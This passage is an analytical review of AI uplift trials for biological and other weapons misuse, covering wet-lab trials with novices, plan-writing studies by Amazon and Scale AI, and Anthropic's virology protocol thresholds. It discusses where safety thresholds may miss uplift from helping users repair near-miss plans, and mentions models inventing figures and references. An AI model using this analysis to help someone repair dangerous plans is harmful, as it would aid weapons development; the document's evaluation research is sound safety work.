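Staff who did not know which group a sample came from checked it against a standard for full success and a lower one for a milestone. In the cell task, for example, participants reached the milestone if they got their cells through the first of three rounds in reasonable health, and succeeded if they got them through all three.

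The trial was in some ways easier than working alone, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. But participants could not consult a model or study outside the sessions, which made it harder.

### Few people finished, with or without models

Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone can't rule out that the models cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

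The trial was too small for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%).

The result does count against the larger effects many people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) collected predictions of the outcome from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Even allowing for chance, the model group's true rate was almost certainly well below 27%.

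The nine people who finished were also unusually capable or lucky. If success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success at the virus task, about two people in each group would have completed both. The actual numbers were at least twice that, which suggests that the same few people tended to do well at both tasks. One or two more such people in either group could have changed the main result.

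In the cell task, the only one with enough successes for this analysis, previous biology experience did not predict success. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success. All the participants were close to beginners, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of real training. The results still support balancing the groups in an uplift trial by ability as well as by experience.

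### Faster progress in the easier tasks

More people succeeded at individual tasks, which makes the groups easier to compare. The success rates below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, and the other figures come from the full paper. The first number in each pair is for the group with models.

| Task | Success | Milestone | Median attempts needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% vs 78% | – | 5 vs 8 |
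| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% vs 55% | 75% vs 64% | 3 vs 4 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% vs 18% | 29% vs 24% | 2 vs 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% vs 12% | 13% vs 13% | 2 vs 2 |
| Measuring a genetic sample | 10% vs 7% | 18% vs 9% | 2 vs 2 |

The models helped most clearly with the cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and half of them had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 in the control group. The difference in final success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% with models, 62.5% without) and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

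The second comparison is less reliable than it appears because it leaves out people after random assignment, which can make the groups less alike even though 64 remained in each. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would show a difference by luck. However, the faster progress and smaller number of attempts also suggest a benefit, which makes it more likely that the benefit is real.

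In the warm-up, too, people with models needed fewer attempts than the control group and took about two days instead of three, though nearly as many people in the control group eventually succeeded. A higher repair rate would produce this pattern. An evaluator who counted only final successes would have seen a gap of four percentage points and missed most of the benefit.

The three harder tasks show a different pattern. Most people never succeeded, and those who did usually took about two attempts, whichever group they were in, so few can have succeeded through a long series of repairs. One reason is that each attempt could take days and some tasks opened only later in the trial. Another possible reason is that many people were repeating a plan that could not work.

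Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people who start a task and persist can put one group ahead at every step. Some steps also involve little skill, so a model that encourages people to start sooner could produce part of this pattern without making them better at laboratory work.

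The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the models could also slightly reduce success.

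### Near misses at the deadline

In the DNA task, participants reached the milestone if they produced at least one of the two pieces with no more than a few errors, and succeeded if they produced both without any. The percentages imply that more people reached the milestone with models than in the control group (22 versus 18), but fewer succeeded (12 versus 14).

Ten people with models and four without therefore ended the trial with a near miss. If half of each group's near misses had become successes with more time, the model group would have gone from trailing 14 to 12 to leading 17 to 16. A trial's deadline can therefore affect which group appears to do better when more people in one group are close to succeeding.

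The lower completion rate after the milestone, 55% against 78%, could mean that models were worse at helping with the last corrections. It could also mean that models helped weaker participants reach the milestone, and those participants then found the rest too hard. The gap could also be due to chance. If models made no difference at that stage, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in nine.

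A milestone is useful for measuring near misses only if people have to pass it to succeed. In the virus task, 14 people with models succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone. The two standards measured different things, and the researchers lowered the standard for success after the trial, before they knew which group each result belonged to. The equal milestone rates in that task therefore don't show that the same number of people in each group came close.

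### Wrong choices that retries did not correct

The DNA task was the only one in which the model group had the lower success rate. This is surprising because the task began with a step that people could do entirely on a computer. They had to work out which components from a supplied collection would fit together and which general method would join them. A model ought to be most useful for this kind of step, which requires no manual skill.

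Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong components. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. In the original coding, however, nearly all of the 60 people with models who requested anything chose correctly, so the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

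Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that only 29 of the 60 participants had a workable plan in their last attempt. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate at the bench among those with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original coding.

Retrying alone did little for the other 31 people, because a wrong component and a clumsy transfer can both leave a participant with nothing usable. They could not easily try every combination either. Someone looking for the one working pair among six components would have 15 pairs to test, which would take eight attempts on average in random order. At three days per attempt, that is 24 days, assuming they never mishandle the correct pair. If they do, they may wrongly rule it out.

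That last possibility also limits the reanalysis, because Rodriguez and colleagues coded each person's final attempt. Someone who tried the right combination early, failed to make it work in the lab and switched to a wrong one would count as having an unworkable plan, even though their original problem was technique and they switched because they misread the failure. Coding every attempt could separate these people from those who never had a workable plan.

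The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined avoided several of the 2025 models' mistakes and also handled poor prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices. Experts already know which facts to include in a prompt, and a model that answers well despite a vague question gives beginners some of that advantage.

Better advice might not have reached every participant, however. Use among the 77 participants with access to models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (small chunks of text) over the trial. Those who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show a result they don't understand.

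### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

Researchers disagree about why the models made so little difference. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. On this view, a model can tell a beginner what to do but can't give them the perceptual and manual skill to do it. The other is that the models of the time gave bad advice that beginners could not recognise as bad.

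If novices were held back mainly by a lack of hands-on skill, models that give better answers should still add little uplift. If the problem was bad advice, later models could produce much more uplift in the same laboratory with the same kind of people.

Several results support the first explanation. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as sterile technique better from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models also lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

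Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Professionals already have the manual skills that beginners lack, so their experience suggests that physical work also limits the value of AI for other reasons, such as the time an experiment takes.

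The cell task is the best evidence for the other side. Experts had expected beginners to find it hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, but more than half the control group succeeded without a teacher or AI. It was also the core task in which models helped most clearly. The models could describe a standard procedure well, and people could follow it. The models did worst on the choice that required no manual skill.

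Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think critics treat all of these as a single barrier, which makes the basic skills look harder to acquire than they are.

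Jia and colleagues show that basic laboratory skills are common by pointing to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual competition to engineer living systems. But most of these people had teachers and colleagues. The Active Site participants had neither, and a person working in secret might have neither.

The trial also gave people less practice than its length suggests. Thirty-nine sessions of four hours come to 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is enough to learn manual techniques, but only just enough to start running procedures reliably and recognising common failures. Someone who persisted for a year might overcome obstacles that stopped most participants, but the trial can't show how many people would, or whether a model would shorten the time.

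Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both their article and the reanalysis. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both explanations in their discussion, suggesting that tests of models overstate what untrained people can get from the models, and that their trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

A rough calculation from the DNA task shows why neither explanation is enough. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If the advice had stayed the same but everyone with a workable plan had done the bench work perfectly, 29 would have succeeded. Either change alone would have roughly doubled the number of successes, but all 60 people would have succeeded only with both.

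The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose the right components may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one task. Of the 12 people who completed the DNA task, four completed all three core tasks. If 25 people had completed the DNA task and a third of them had completed all three, the model group's overall success rate would have been about 11%, compared with 6.6% in the control group. A trial of this size would probably not have detected that difference.

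Bad advice also explains a lack of uplift only if the control group made fewer of the same mistakes. Fourteen people completed the DNA task without models. Rodriguez and colleagues' counts cover only the group with models, so they don't show how many people in the control group chose unworkable plans based on what they read online. If just as many did, the models were no worse than a search engine at this step, though they could have been much better.

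### A model that revised a procedure from results

One way to separate advice from manual skill is to let a model make the decisions while trained people do the lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) described such an experiment, run with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to make a routine, harmless laboratory procedure more efficient. In each round, it proposed eight to ten variations, scientists carried them out, and it received the best results before proposing the next batch. Each round took a day or two, and the scientists gave no advice.

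The procedure had two parts. GPT-5 revised the first over five rounds and 44 variations, which made it 2.6 times as efficient. It proposed 13 variations of the second in a single round, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. Together the changes produced 79 times as much usable output from the same starting material.

These results don't show that one round is better than five, because the two parts were different problems and the second may have had more room for improvement. OpenAI also notes that its fixed prompts kept the model searching for new ideas when it could have been refining the good ones it had already found.

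The experiment shows how laboratory feedback can be misleading when a model uses it to repair its outputs. The scientists measured each variation only once during the five rounds. When they later retested the eight best, many of the gains shrank. This happens because the highest of many noisy measurements include some that are high through luck rather than real improvement. A lucky result can also affect the next round, since the model builds on whatever appeared to work. The strongest variation to survive retesting came from the fifth round.

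A beginner who gets one result a day has the same problem and is less likely to notice it. If an attempt succeeds by luck after a change that made no difference, the beginner may keep the change and be puzzled when the next attempt fails. Repeating each test would help, but it would halve the number of changes the beginner could try before the deadline.

The 79-fold gain does not measure uplift, because nobody attempted the same improvement without a model and trained scientists did the bench work. The procedure also worked from the start, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-5 could diagnose a complete failure. It did show that a 2025 model could use laboratory results to choose what to change next, if someone competent carried out its instructions.

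The same project included a small test of how much lab technique matters. A robot carried out both the standard procedure and an improved version from the first round. The improvement was 2.1-fold for the robot, similar to the 2.4-fold that people had obtained. But the robot's output was about ten times lower than theirs, which OpenAI attributes to factors such as less precise handling of liquids and cells. The robot still obtained a usable result from the same instructions. Whether poor technique prevents success or only reduces the yield depends on how much output the task requires.

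### The Los Alamos pilot

The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues shows individual retries in more detail. The participants were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work, and the five in the model group used OpenAI's o1. Each attempt took three days.

Five of the six failed first attempts ended on the second day. The paper describes the second attempts inconsistently, but its results for each participant show that four people in the model group and three in the control group had completed all the steps by the end. The second attempt therefore reduced the model group's lead from two people to one.

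Among those who had finished, a final laboratory test found the intended product for three of the four people in the model group and two of the three in the control group. The remaining person in each group had passed every daily check but did not have the product. The one in the model group had passed on the first attempt and did not try again, because nothing had indicated a failure.

The numbers of retries in the two groups also aren't directly comparable. Two of the four control participants who tried again restarted from the second day, while both of those in the model group repeated the whole procedure. In both groups, experts helped participants who got stuck locate the fault, so the pilot can't show how well a novice and a model would have located it together without that help.

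While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This confused them, but they could see that the button wasn't there. A beginner who is told to use the wrong component has no similar way to notice the error. The harm from a model's errors therefore depends partly on whether the user can check them against something visible.

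Because several people in the control group could complete the procedure, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend adding obstacles that are hard to diagnose, such as a mislabelled sample. These would work like the planted faults in the debugging experiments, so researchers would know exactly what each participant had to find. Like those experiments, though, the trial would mostly test near misses.

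The other suggestion is to base the size of a trial on the persistence of the person it is meant to represent. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the proposed group size is at least 100. Such a person would make about 100 attempts on average before giving up, similar to the total from 100 participants who each try once. But the attacker's later attempts draw on earlier ones, while each participant starts from nothing. The trial could therefore miss what a single person might learn over a year. It could also overstate that person's chances if they are stuck on a bad plan.

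### Newer models and trained users

Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be the most direct way to settle how much bad advice mattered, but no one appears to have published a repeat yet. After learning the 2025 result, but before the reanalysis, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. The rough calculation above suggests that better advice on a single task would bring the completion rate to about 11%, so their forecast for 2026 may be too low.

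Newer models also have weaknesses that would matter in such a trial. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks, to test how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still falls short in places. Troubleshooting also requires choosing the next experiment, and even the best agents tested by Reilly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely chose the right one. The grading criteria came from the original laboratory's decisions, so the agents may have lost marks for reasonable alternatives. Even so, a novice who depends on a model to choose the next repair would often get a different answer from the one experienced scientists chose.

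The 2025 trial may also have understated what the models it tested could do. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in an article for METR that such trials measure both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, and that people may take a long time to learn. Other companies may take months to build tools that make a model easier to use. Four hours of training and eight weeks of practice would capture only part of the resulting improvement.

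Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and participants gained access to some of them partway through. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any one model's release, to check whether developers' quicker tests still predict what people can do.

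There seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists. Righetti argues that researchers should begin piloting such trials now, because they will be harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and when the work is new, there is no established result to judge it against.

Experts might gain more than the Active Site participants did, because they could reject a wrong component and carry out a good suggestion properly. But experts in the control group would also be much better at fixing mistakes. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to give experts a task they often fail without AI, and enough time to recover from failures.

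## Trials that grade written plans and answers

In many uplift trials, participants write a plan or answer questions, with or without an AI model, and do no laboratory work. Experts or an answer key determine the score. These trials take hours or days instead of months, and they can cover work that would be too dangerous to carry out.

These trials score the result as a first attempt, even though a participant may talk with the model for hours and redraft the text many times. A repair loop starts with a failure, and nothing fails until a grader reads the final version, when the participant has already finished. Before then, the only warnings come from conflicting sources, the model's assessment of its own work and whatever the participant already knows.

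*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* summarises two early examples, both from 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the plans' viability (P = 0.64). With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable, and the models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, which may be a sign that people who know more also gain more.

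### Writing a plan and improving one

Amazon's own study, in the same paper, was much larger, with 527 usable submissions in four weapon domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Participants were novices, which in three domains meant they had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field, while the nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

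Amazon wanted to measure two kinds of uplift separately. Generative uplift is the gain when a model helps someone create a plan from scratch. Revisionist uplift is the gain when it helps someone improve a plan they already have, which is closer to repair. The study used three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Revised it with the model |
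| Control | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Did not take part |
| Model from the start | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

The researchers estimated generative uplift by comparing the third group's plans with all the first-day plans from the other two groups. They estimated revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's original plans.

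At least two technical experts and two experts on the operations of violent groups graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. Among other things, the technical experts rated the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of every stage. Amazon decided in advance that a model gave "material uplift" in a domain if at least one rating improved by at least 10% of its scale and by more than chance would explain. Both kinds of uplift had to meet this standard.

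The model exceeded the thresholds only in the radiological domain. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, revision with the model came close to the threshold on operational ratings but showed no uplift on technical ratings. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

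In at least one domain, which Amazon's researchers do not name, the two kinds of uplift were both statistically significant but in opposite directions. A model could help someone write a plan from scratch and still make a sound plan worse, for example by replacing a part that would have worked. The reverse is also possible, because a model may be better at finding faults in a plan than at writing one. In either case, an evaluator who measured only one kind of uplift would misjudge the model.

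In the radiological domain, technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of being carried through, on average, compared with 17% for plans that people wrote alone and then revised with the model, even though the revisers had ten hours instead of six. The revisers may have kept the structure of a weak first plan, much as small models in the repair tests returned nearly the same failed program. However, operational experts rated the revised plans higher on average, at 28% compared with 21%. Different people wrote the two sets, with 35 in one group and 43 in the other, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

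### The missing group

Nobody in Amazon's study revised a plan without the model, so the measured revisionist uplift combines the model's help with the effect of four more hours of work, a night's rest and a second look at the plan.

Suppose the average accuracy is 4 out of 10 after the first day and 5 after the second. That gain is 10% of the scale, which meets Amazon's threshold. But if people who revised with only the internet would have reached 4.6, the model contributed 0.4 points, well below the threshold. A fourth group that worked without the model on both days would have provided the internet-only score.

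More time usually helps, so the design probably exaggerates revisionist uplift. If plans in the domain with opposite effects got worse on the second day despite the extra hours, the comparison may also understate the harm the model did.

### A threshold that requires both kinds of uplift

Amazon required both kinds of uplift so that it could be confident a result was not statistical noise. Requiring both lowers the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of missing a real effect. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each kind when it exists, and the two results are independent, it will detect both only 64% of the time.

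The rule also excludes a model that helps only with repair. Such a model could turn many near misses into workable plans without crossing the threshold, because it would not help someone starting from nothing. This matters most for users who already have a nearly workable plan, whether they wrote it or got it elsewhere. A model that helps only with first drafts would not cross the threshold either.

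It is also unclear how strictly Amazon applied the rule. The results mark the radiological domain as meeting the rule, but the accompanying text describes significant uplift in that domain only for plans written from scratch.

### What the graders recorded

Amazon told graders to take errors into account in their ratings, but not to identify which steps were wrong or explain why. Graders could otherwise have separated near misses from failures of approach. As it is, a low accuracy score could mean one serious mistake or many small ones.

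The guidelines allowed graders to excuse one kind of near miss. Participants were short of time, while a real adversary might have weeks, so graders could give a high completeness score to a bare list of steps if they were fairly sure the author could have filled in the details. An author who left out a crucial step still lost marks.

Graders also rated each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so their ratings can be used to see how concentrated a plan's problems are. For example, two four-stage plans could each have a 41% chance of success overall, one with an 80% chance at every stage and the other with three certain stages and a 41% chance at the fourth. Perfecting one stage would raise the first plan to 51% and the second to 100%, so only the second is a near miss. Amazon published only averages across plans, so readers can't tell how many plans were of each type.

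Participants seem to have asked the model many separate questions and done little extended troubleshooting with it. The chat records contain 6,829 conversations and 27,766 messages, or about four messages per conversation. People who used the model had about 19 conversations each.

Amazon excluded experts partly on the grounds that their existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. A control group of experts would remove that problem, since both groups would start with the same ability. Because the study excluded experts, it leaves open whether they would gain more than novices from revising a plan with the model.

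### Novices answering difficult biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of tasks, most of them questions with known answers. Novices were people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the coding and design tasks. Participants with access to AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

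Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (about 1 to 19 for the control group). By either measure, the gain is much larger than in the Active Site laboratory trial.

The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without models. This removes differences in ability from the comparison, but it also means the results for six of the eight sets come from the same ten people.

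On three of the sets, participants had to select every correct statement from a list, and one wrong selection made the whole answer wrong. Because this scoring gives near misses no credit, the researchers also counted how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to get the right answer. Novices with models were closer to the right answer than the control group at every check, so their advantage did not depend on the strict scoring.

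An answer that needs only one change may still be hard to fix. With eight statements on the list, there are eight possible single changes, and a participant who doesn't know the subject can't tell which one to make.

### Revision without feedback

Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence every 30 minutes. On most sets, scores rose over time for people with models and barely changed for the control group. Even though participants had no outside feedback, an evaluator who stopped after half an hour would have understated the uplift, as in Case A of the earlier probability model.

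The researchers suggest that the models helped more by correcting errors than by explaining things or finding information. They used AI to classify participants' written responses, and estimated that access to models raised the share describing the correction of a major error by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67). This estimate is important to the question of repair, but it is fragile. Without statistical adjustment, 17% of participants with models and 10% of those without described such a correction at least once, although the researchers did not intend these figures for comparison. Responses from people with models were also more than twice as long, which left more room to mention a correction. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful help they received.

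Participants were also poor judges of when to stop revising. When they said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 0.45 with models and about 0.35 in the control group. The models made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but people who are certain of a wrong answer have no reason to keep revising it.

### When the model did better alone

On several question sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so these novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a model alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42.

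About 83% of participants who had access to models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may replace correct answers as readily as wrong ones. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

An evaluator who tests only the model could therefore overstate what a novice would get from it. But a novice can learn to defer to a model much faster than they can learn biology, so a result like this may not last. The result also depends on the task. In the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models and models alone both scored 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the control group.

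On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. The researchers think this suggests that working back and forth with a model adds value on more open questions. The evidence is weak because only one participant attempted each of the 18 questions in the sample, and a few people had found questions from the set online.

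The novices also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test (0.28 against 0.22). But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. More time might have let the experts catch some of their mistakes.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has run a series of trials with people who have doctoral-level training in biology. In the later trials, at least, they had no background in weapons or defence. Participants write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists have published. Graders mark it against a 96-point scheme that includes 18 critical-failure checks. According to Anthropic, failing any one of these checks guarantees that the whole procedure fails.

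The table combines results from three Anthropic system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it uses Anthropic's revised figures, which replace the 5.8 failures and score of 0.67 first reported.

| Who wrote the protocol | Time allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | 0.50 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 | 0.61 |
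| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 0.52 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | – | 4.0 | – |

People with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5, but they had a day less. The groups were also small, with 10 to 12 people each in the three most recent trials, so differences between neighbouring models may reflect the time limit or chance as much as the model.

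The control groups had only the internet. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that the model group scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4. Dividing the original scores by these ratios gives a control score of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. Doubling the time seems to have raised unaided scores by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate is rough because different people took part in each trial, but it is two-thirds of the improvement Amazon's threshold required. It suggests that a second day of work could account for a substantial part of Amazon's revisionist uplift.

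Anthropic correctly compared each model group with a control group that had the same amount of time. If it had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the earlier two-day control group, the ratio would have been about 2.4, above the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as an important warning sign.

### What a count of critical failures means

Anthropic's other warning sign was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the model group. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered this threshold to 1.8, saying the new figure better represents the obstacles people would face in carrying out a complex protocol. The next model in the series, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, low enough to cross the old threshold but far above the new one.

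The reason for the change is partly sound. If each critical failure is fatal, a protocol with four of them fails just as surely as one with nine. But a protocol with one also fails, so only the share of protocols with no critical failures should matter. No participant in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. An average count is informative only if somebody can repair some of the failures, and then the important question is how many they can repair.

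The table gives the chance that no critical failures would remain, assuming a user finds and fixes each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Average critical failures | User fixes 50% | User fixes 70% | User fixes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 1.8 (current threshold) | 29% | 53% | 83% |

A person who can fix 90% of the failures in an average protocol from the Opus 4.6 group would do about as well as a person who can fix 70% of the failures in a protocol at the current threshold. The user's ability to fix failures can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in the model. Anthropic points out that even a protocol with no critical failures would be hard to carry out in the laboratory, so these figures are not the chances of real success.

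People like the participants are unlikely to reach the higher repair rates, because the participants left these failures in despite having doctoral-level training, 16 hours and a model to question. An agent running Mythos Preview without a biologist averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the same model. The difference means little with only five agent runs and 12 participants, but there is no sign that the biologists repaired more failures than they introduced. Reaching 70% or 90% would probably take a specialist, or laboratory results that show what went wrong.

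### Which errors an expert could fix

Anthropic reports average counts, but not which of the 18 checks people failed or how hard each failure would be to correct. Its descriptions of other exercises, in which experts questioned the models at length, partly answer these questions.

Some errors are easy for an expert to repair. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions arithmetic mistakes and invented references. An expert can redo a calculation or look up a reference, and the rest of the plan may not need to change. Anthropic also found estimates from Claude Mythos 5.1 that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. An expert who knows roughly how large a number should be can spot such an error at once.

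Other errors take more work to find. Mythos 5 presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, so the only way to tell which were reliable was to derive each one again. An expert could do this, but would lose much of the time the model had saved.

A third kind of failure leaves little to repair because the approach itself is wrong. Testers repeatedly found that the models chose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. In a trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found cases where the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. No plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model, but the trial had no control group for measuring what the model added.

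Specialists who questioned Mythos Preview in a separate exercise got further. Most reached a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. These plans would count as near misses for a specialist. But Anthropic notes that such experts can reach a credible plan without the model, so it relied mainly on their ratings of how much the model had helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time.

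One specialist who tested Claude Opus 4.5 over two days found that it made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it. Testers of two later models found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, while Mythos 5.1 readily revised its optimistic plans once someone challenged them. However, a model that revises its plans readily may also abandon a sound step when a novice objects to it.

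### Do specialists still have an advantage?

Anthropic studied this question with a harmless exercise in protecting crops from disease. Biologists worked in teams with people skilled at using AI models, and some teams included a plant disease specialist. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The same result could also occur if specialists had a small advantage.

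When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using five teams, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic attributes the specialists' remaining advantage to their ability to notice small technical problems and suggest alternatives. In one case, they saw a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. A problem of that size lowers a written grade by only a few marks but might decide whether the plan works in the field, so written grades may understate the value of finding such faults.

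All of these teams had the model, so the exercise compares kinds of users and does not measure uplift. The graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours each team had. That suggests a large gain in speed, but no team worked without AI to test the estimate.

Anthropic does not list the virology protocol trial, which did include an internet-only group, among its evaluations for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encourages the company to expand its evaluations that involve human participants and to work with third parties on new tests. It notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, and that the company now mainly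 asks whether its models can replace or accelerate experts. A comparison group of experts without the model is especially important for that question, because experts can repair many of their own plans.

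## Records of real misuse attempts

In uplift trials, researchers choose the task and the deadline, but real attackers choose their own goals, may work for months, and can drop a difficult target for an easier one. AI companies and security agencies investigate some of these attackers and publish their findings, which offer some evidence of what people do when a model's output fails and they have something to gain by fixing it.

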